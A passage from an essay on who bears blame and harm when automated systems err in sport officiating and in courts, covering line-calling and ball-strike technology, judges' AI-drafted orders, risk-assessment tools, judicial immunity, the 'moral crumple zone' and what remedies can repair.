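| Judge | Reversal on appeal, discipline | Immunity from claims for damages |
| Operator or court staff | Discipline by the employer | The employer rarely names them |
| League or court | Public criticism, pressure to change its rules | It usually writes the rules and runs the inquiry |
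| Supplier | Lost contracts, claims from its customer | Contract terms, trade secrecy |

In sport, the main legal protection is the field-of-play doctrine. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which hears disputes from the Olympics and many individual sports, will not normally change a decision that officials made during play, even if it was plainly wrong. It makes an exception for bad faith, such as a bribe. At the 2004 Olympics, gymnastics judges set the difficulty score for a routine by Yang Tae-young of South Korea a tenth of a point too low, and he missed the gold medal by less than that. The sport's federation admitted the mistake and suspended the judges, but CAS did not change the result, partly because nobody could know how Yang would have performed on the last apparatus if he had been leading.

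The doctrine makes most sense for judgements that an official has to make on the spot. An operator who selects the wrong microphone has made no judgement about the game, so respect for the official's view is a poor reason to protect the result. The need for a final result is still a reason to protect it, since the umpires in Adelaide could hardly have cancelled all the play after Carey survived.

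Sports bodies also discourage attacks on their officials. In 2024 Nottingham Forest was fined £750,000 for criticising a video assistant referee on social media, according to 2 Hare Court. Such fines protect officials from abuse, but they can make clubs more cautious about legitimate complaints.

Judges have stronger protection. In the United States, nobody can win damages from a judge over a judicial act, even a careless or malicious one, unless the judge clearly had no jurisdiction. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a judge who had approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised without the girl's knowledge. The rule lets judges decide cases without fear that the losing party will sue them. A party can still appeal, and a commentator quoted by The Washington Times suggested that judicial conduct commissions could deal with misuse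 of AI, but neither route compensates anyone for the harm a judge's order has caused.

Suppliers often have no contract with the people their systems affect. InsideSport reported that Australia's host broadcasters hire cricket's review technology and had chosen Snicko partly to save money. Cricket Australia therefore had to put its questions to the supplier "through the broadcasters" (RNZ, 2025). Mitchell Starc, an Australian bowler, asked why the sport's governing body does not pay for one system across all matches (Malcolm, 2025). That would not prevent every mistake, but the organisation that writes the review rules could then also set the supplier's testing requirements and penalties.

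Suing the maker of a risk tool is harder still. In New Jersey, a court released a man who allegedly killed June Rodgers's son days later. She brought a product-liability claim against the foundation behind the PSA, the risk tool the state used. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeal court ruled that the PSA was not a product under that law, because it was not a physical object and the foundation did not distribute it commercially. A company that sells its tool could use only the first of those arguments. But it might also keep its formula secret, which would make a fault hard to prove.

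These protections are easier to defend separately than together. A judge needs independence, a free tool differs from a defective car, and a company has some interest in keeping its methods from competitors. But a person harmed by a bad score may find that the judge is immune, the developer is not liable, and the clerk who entered the data is anonymous. Compensation from the government that adopted the tool would close much of this gap without making judges afraid to rule, and would give the government a financial reason to test the tool.

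### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a common pattern in which a person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology. She calls that person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, had to work out what was happening, and they later received much of the blame.

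The idea predicts that blame will shift from the system to the nearest person who could not have prevented the failure. The cases here only partly support it.

| Case | Who could have prevented the failure | Who took the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Wimbledon | Operator and the officials monitoring the system | They did, and so did the umpire |
| Ashes | Snicko operator and supplier | The supplier |
| Federal orders | Judges and their staff | Staff in the judges' letters, judges in the Senate |
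| Esquel conviction | Judge | Judge |
| Rodríguez's score | Prison staff | Nobody in particular |

Wimbledon fits Elish's idea most closely. Bolton repeatedly said that the system had worked "optimally" and that the human part of the operation had failed. Helwerth was among the people she blamed, although nobody had told him the system was off. She also treated the off switch as separate from the technology, though it was part of the system's design, and the club changed that design within hours. But Helwerth had more control than Elish's idea implies. He could not have prevented the system from missing the call, but he could have made the call himself, and by Pavlyuchenkova's account he thought the ball was out. It is fair to criticise him for ordering a replay, but not for the system being off.

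The Ashes case does not fit, because although Gaffaney gave the wrong decision in front of a large audience, Atherton defended him and the supplier took full responsibility. But the supplier attributed the mistake to its operator, so some of the blame may have shifted to a junior employee. A system that does not warn an operator who selects the wrong microphone also has a design fault.

In the federal cases, the judges tried to shift blame down to their staff. In their letters, they acknowledged failures in their review process but traced the errors to an intern and a clerk. Grassley rejected that as an excuse and said of the judges, "The buck stops with them". He was right about the orders, because the judges decided how their chambers checked drafts. The intern was responsible for breaking a rule, but an intern's mistake should not be enough to produce a federal ruling.

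The Esquel judge also had real control, since he chose the tool and signed the result. The highest court's rule that the signer answers for everything is fair to a judge in that position. It would be less fair to a judge whose court required her to use drafts, gave her 60 a day and disciplined her for misreading one. She would have formal authority but too little time to use it, which is when a moral crumple zone is most likely.

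Elish's idea explains who absorbs the blame for a failure but not who bears the harm. In Rodríguez's case, the harm fell on a prisoner, who spent longer in custody, and it would have happened whether or not anyone took the blame. Investigators who look only for an unfairly blamed official could miss failures in which officials escape blame altogether.

### Named umpires and anonymous errors

Baseball's 2026 automated ball-strike (ABS) challenge system comes closer to a moral crumple zone than most of these incidents, though the stakes are much lower. Umpires cannot reject an ABS ruling, even when the tracking is wrong. If ABS overturns a correct call, the public record shows a mistake by the umpire and none by the machine.

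Those records name umpires. Jacobs (2026) reports in *MLB's robot-assisted strike zone is exposing umpire errors in real time* that by 2 April 2026, a week into the season, players had won 78 per cent of their challenges to C.B. Bucknor's calls, compared with a league average of 55 per cent. In one game, players won six of eight challenges. In the two they lost, the pitch was a tenth of an inch from the edge of the zone, while one of Bucknor's overturned calls was wrong by 2.7 inches.

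It was too early to judge Bucknor by the 78 per cent figure, and an overturn rate is a poor measure of accuracy anyway. Umpire Scorecards provides better evidence because it grades every call. Jacobs reports that it ranked Bucknor last over the previous five years, with about 254 fewer correct calls than expected. Publishing that kind of rating is fairer to umpires than publishing overturn rates.

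The public rarely gets as much information about the machines' accuracy as about the umpires'. A league's records show how often its system overturned a named umpire, but not how often the system was wrong. Operators' mistakes are also hard to count. The mistake at Wimbledon came to light because a ball was so far out that a player stopped, and the Snicko mistake because the batter admitted he had probably hit the ball.

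Courts disclose even less about individual judges. A single override may appear in a public file, but courts seldom publish how often each judge rejects a tool or how those decisions turn out. Angelova and colleagues graded 62 bail judges without naming the city they worked in. In 2019, France made it a crime to reuse judges' names to analyse or compare their decisions.

Publishing bail judges' failure rates by name would give them a reason to detain more people, since needless detentions would not count against them. An umpire cannot hide mistakes this way, because a camera measures every pitch. Courts could still publish totals for each courthouse and give judges their individual results in private. Most courts keep both secret, so the public cannot see whether human oversight has any effect.

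Mistakes in court orders can disappear from view too. Wingate and Neals both removed their faulty orders from the public record, saying they did not want anyone to cite them by mistake. Grassley asked them to restore the originals, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Wingate refused, but his order stayed public because Mississippi's attorney general had attached a copy to one of her filings. If the judges had left the original orders on the record and marked them as withdrawn, no one would have relied on them and the mistakes would have stayed visible.

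This also makes published counts unreliable. The Washington Times reported that in August 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin had nearly 250 cases of AI-invented material in his database, only four of which involved judges' rulings. Judges may make such mistakes less often than lawyers. But an opponent and a judge check a lawyer's brief, while a judge's errors may go unreported unless the losing side notices them and is willing to complain. Grassley feared that nobody would have caught the two federal judges' errors if the losing side had been poor or had no lawyer.

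### What a remedy can put right

A replayed point seems like a complete remedy, but Pavlyuchenkova had already won the one in question. Suppose a player wins 60 per cent of the points on her serve and will go to deuce if she loses the replay. From deuce, she has to get two points ahead, and her chance of winning the game is

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 69 per cent.

Her chance of winning the game when the replay begins is therefore

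0.6 + (0.4 × 0.69) ≈ 88 per cent.

The correct call would have given her the game, so the replay lowers her chance of winning it by about 12 percentage points. The drop is smaller if she leads 40–15 or 40–0. A replay is a reasonable compromise when nobody knows where the ball landed, but awarding the point is fairer when the umpire is confident that the ball was out.

England got less back in Adelaide, where the match referee restored their lost review but not the wicket. Carey added 34 runs to the 72 he already had, though that doesn't measure the damage exactly, because the next batter might have scored more or fewer. If someone had discovered before the next ball that the wrong microphone had been used, the umpires could have corrected the decision without undoing any later play.

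Correcting a court order can take longer and still be useful. Neals's second opinion left the shareholders and the company in the same position as the first, apart from the delay and legal costs. The Esquel conviction shows that a remedy can create problems of its own, since the annulment would have required a new trial and its reversal left the original appeal undecided.

No such correction is possible for time in custody. A board that fixes a prisoner's risk score can release him, but it cannot return the time he has already served. Compensation helps where the law allows it, though someone who lost a job or missed a child's birth during a wrongful detention may never fully recover. Courts therefore have more reason than sports leagues to find errors before a decision takes effect. The mistake in Rodríguez's case was on the form before the board saw his score. Courts could give each defendant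 the completed assessment before the hearing, with time to correct it, and require a prompt second hearing for anyone detained on a disputed entry.
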